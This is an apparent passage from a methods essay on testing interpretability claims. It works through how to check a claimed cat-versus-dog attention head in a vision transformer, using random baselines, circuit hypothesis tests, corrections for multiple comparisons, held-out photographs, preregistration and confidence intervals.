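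Méloux and colleagues did not test patching, and the control needs some adjustment for it. A vision transformer with random weights doesn't recognise cats, so it has no correct answer to flip. Patching its heads still changes the scores, and one of the 144 heads will always have the largest effect. A fair comparison would use the top head's share of the total effect. If that share is as large in random networks as in the trained one, the top head's prominence is not evidence of what the network learned.

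A fully random network is also a weak baseline, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest alternatives such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network. For Joseph's head, one could keep the first eleven layers and randomise only the last attention stage. A random head there could push in the same direction across many pictures, because its weights are arbitrary but fixed. The trained head would therefore need a larger effect than random heads usually have, as well as a consistent direction.

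### Formal tests for circuits

A claim about a circuit is also a claim about the rest of the network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three parts of such a claim.

1. *Equivalence.* The circuit by itself should beat the full network on about half the examples and lose on the other half. It fails if its share of wins is reliably outside 40% to 60%.
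2. *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should have no relation to the full network's scores.
3. *Minimality.* Every connection should matter. To judge this, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, on the assumption that these do nothing useful, and compared the effect of removing a real connection with the effect of removing an added one.

They applied the tests to two circuits that a compiler had built into small transformers and to four that other researchers had found in trained language models.

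| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Equivalence is an odd standard because a circuit fails if it scores 0.001 below the full network on every example, but passes if it scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest. A circuit also passes the first two tests whenever the data don't show a clear difference, so having less data makes these tests easier to pass. Shi and colleagues note that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

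The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Other researchers had used both circuits as benchmarks for automatic searches, so a search that correctly left out the unnecessary connections would have scored lower.

Two further tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits built from random paths through the network. All four circuits did well when tested on their own. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole network. Removing any of the four also did more harm than removing the same number of connections from outside it.

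A large drop in performance after removing a circuit doesn't by itself show that the circuit is a good one, because the damage also depends on the state of the rest of the network. For the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits, giving corrupted values to every connection in the network did less harm than giving them to the circuit alone. This did not happen when the researchers used zeros instead.

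### Transistors that stopped one game

Controls can rule out rival explanations without revealing what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) intervened on a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, a system that engineers understand completely. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether three games could still draw their first frame. Of these interventions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, a little under half, made no difference.

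Some of the 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that Donkey Kong happened to need while starting up and the other two games did not, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

These transistors would pass several of the usual controls. The simulation gives the same result every time, most other transistors don't have the effect, and the other two games still start. The finding would also hold in every copy of the chip, because each copy has the same transistor in the same place. But a game can need a part that isn't specific to that game. Likewise, a head that affects a model's output for cats and dogs but not bananas might respond to fur or pointed ears.

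Testing more games would probably have left fewer transistors that seemed specific to one game, which is a reason to test a head on many classes. Jonas and Kording suggest a more direct remedy: controlling exactly what the chip computes so that only one operation is running. For images, the nearest equivalent is a pair of pictures that differ in a single feature, such as the same cat with its ears up in one and folded in the other.

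### Choosing a head and measuring it

Suppose none of the 144 heads in a ViT-B affects the cat-minus-dog difference on average, and someone tests each of them at the 5% level. About seven heads (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) will appear to have an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each head has to pass at about the 0.035% level.

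The size of the largest effect is also misleading. Under the table's assumptions, all 144 heads have a true average effect of zero, and each head's effect varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Photographs tested | Largest average effect we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.13 |

When a search selects the component with the largest measured effect, that measurement tends to be an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* gives the example of oil-field auctions, where the company that most overestimates the reserves tends to win. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, finds that the exaggeration is worst when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the leading options are nearly tied. A search on one photograph, in a network where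 several heads do similar work, meets all three conditions.

Correcting for the number of tests makes the exaggeration of effect sizes worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out for brain scans. Suppose a head's true effect is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1. The estimate passes an ordinary 5% test about half the time, and the estimates that pass average 0.28. With the Bonferroni correction, only about 6% pass, and they average 0.40, twice the true effect.

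The remedy is to choose the head on one set of photographs and measure its effect on another. Any luck that made the head rank first on the first set doesn't carry over, so the second measurement is right on average. If the researcher tests only one head on the second set, there is also no need to correct for 144 comparisons. The margin of error is wider, however, because fewer photographs are left for the measurement.

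Huang ranked all 144 heads on each half of the copying data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. But a program had generated every example from the same template. Photographs differ from each other far more, so rankings from two halves of an image dataset may agree less closely.

### A replication of the cat-dog head

Joseph chose head 4 on her own picture, so any new picture is a fair test of it. The following set, using photographs from outside the network's training data, would answer most of the open questions.

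| Photographs | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby and Border Collie together | 200 | The original claim |
| Tabby alone | 100 | Whether the answer changes to a dog or to another cat |
| Border Collie alone | 100 | Whether the head does anything when no cat is present |
| Other breeds of cat and dog together | 100 | Whether the effect extends beyond one pair of classes |
| Two unrelated objects together | 100 | Whether the head affects any contest between two objects |

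The photographs that show both animals should have starting margins ranging from near zero to several points. Pasting a cut-out cat next to a dog would make the margin easy to adjust by resizing the cat, but the pasted edges could create cues of their own. A sensible design would use mostly natural photographs and check that the composites give similar results.

For every photograph with both animals, software can paint out the cat, the dog, or both. The experimenter can then copy head 4's value from the original into the version without the cat, and vice versa. Replacing the value in the original with an average, with zeros, and with the value from an unrelated dog photograph would show how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

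The experimenter should record the tabby and Border Collie logits separately each time, along with the highest-scoring class. To find out whether head 4 stands out, the experimenter can search all 144 heads using half of the 200 photographs, then measure the head with the largest effect on the other half. Testing every head on all 200 photographs, with four replacement values and in both directions, takes only 230,400 runs, equivalent to fewer than five passes through ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

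The photographs also need to be independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated related measurements as independent, and suspected the same of another 36%. Combining 10 cat photographs with 10 dog photographs gives 100 pairs, but these are not independent because each photograph appears in 10 of them. If the choice of cat photograph and the choice of dog photograph each account for 40% of the variation in the effect, the average over those 100 pairs is only about as precise as an average over 12 unrelated pairs.

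Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe a related error in brain research, where researchers generalise beyond the pictures they used without allowing for variation between pictures. Without that allowance, the conclusions technically apply only to those pictures. Running the same photographs through the network many times would not show whether a result holds for others, because the sample is the set of photographs, not the runs.

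Before running any experiments, the researcher should write down a prediction that could be wrong. For example, they might predict that removing the cat evidence that head 4 delivers will lower the cat-minus-dog difference by at least 0.5 on average, mostly by lowering the tabby score, and that the same patch to any other head in layer 11 will lower the difference by less. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, shows that this is practical. The researchers registered their experiments and main predictions in advance and labelled later analyses as additions. They also repeated 102 of their measurements on a second collection of text and concluded that one pattern was specific to the first.

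If the patch flips the answer on 60 of 100 new photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 50% to 69%.

| Flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 15 of 25 | 41% to 77% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

One flip on one picture gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the flip rate, even before we account for Joseph choosing the head because it produced the flip.

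The 60% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because it depends on how many of the photographs had narrow margins. Suppose the next-best head flips 45 of the same 100 photographs. We can then compare the heads photograph by photograph. If they have 40 flips in common, head 4 alone flips 20 photographs and the other head alone flips 5. A split as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the difference is more convincing than it may look from the heads' intervals, which overlap (the other head's is 36% to 55%). The average change in the logit difference would be more informative still. With a standard deviation of 1.0 between photographs, 100 of them would be enough to estimate that average to within about 0.2.

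Testing retrained networks comes last because it takes the most compute. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it also exists in a copy trained from another random seed. For the cat-dog head, the researcher would search each copy on the first half of the photographs for the head that delivers the most cat evidence to the class token, then measure that head on the second half. The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, or some head in every copy will seem to qualify.

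### Which results would support which claim

The claims about head 4 range from one picture to a whole family of networks, and each needs a different result.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The head mattered on the original picture | A rerun of Joseph's code gives the same flip, with the scores and the inserted value on record |
| It carries evidence for the cat on that picture | The value from the version without the cat lowers the tabby score and barely changes the Border Collie score |
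| It pushes the same way on other pictures with both animals | The average change on new photographs is reliably in the predicted direction, at wide margins as well as narrow ones, and larger than for matched heads |
| It separates cats from dogs | The effect extends to other breeds and to photographs of one animal, and is much smaller for two breeds of cat or two unrelated objects |
| The network makes the decision there | The vectors entering layer 11 don't yet settle which animal it is, and without the head the network can't tell cats from dogs |
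| Vision transformers of this kind have such a head | A head that meets the same rule turns up in most retrained copies |

The third claim seems the best one to test first, because it is Joseph's own question and needs only new photographs and one trained network. A null result would also be useful if the interval is narrow. An interval of −0.1 to +0.1 for the average change would rule out any sizeable general effect, but an interval of −1 to +1 would not.

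The claim that the network decides there is the most likely to fail, since Joseph's other demonstration suggested that the network had identified a cat before the last layer. The transistors are also most relevant to this claim. Even if the network couldn't tell cats from dogs without head 4, that would only show that the decision depends on the head. To show that the head makes the decision, someone would have to explain how it turns undecided inputs into a decided output, then use that explanation to predict its response to untested pictures.

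For the last claim, the number of retrained copies limits what anyone can conclude. Even if all five of five retrained copies had a matching head, the 95% interval for the share of such networks that have one would run from about 48% to 100%.
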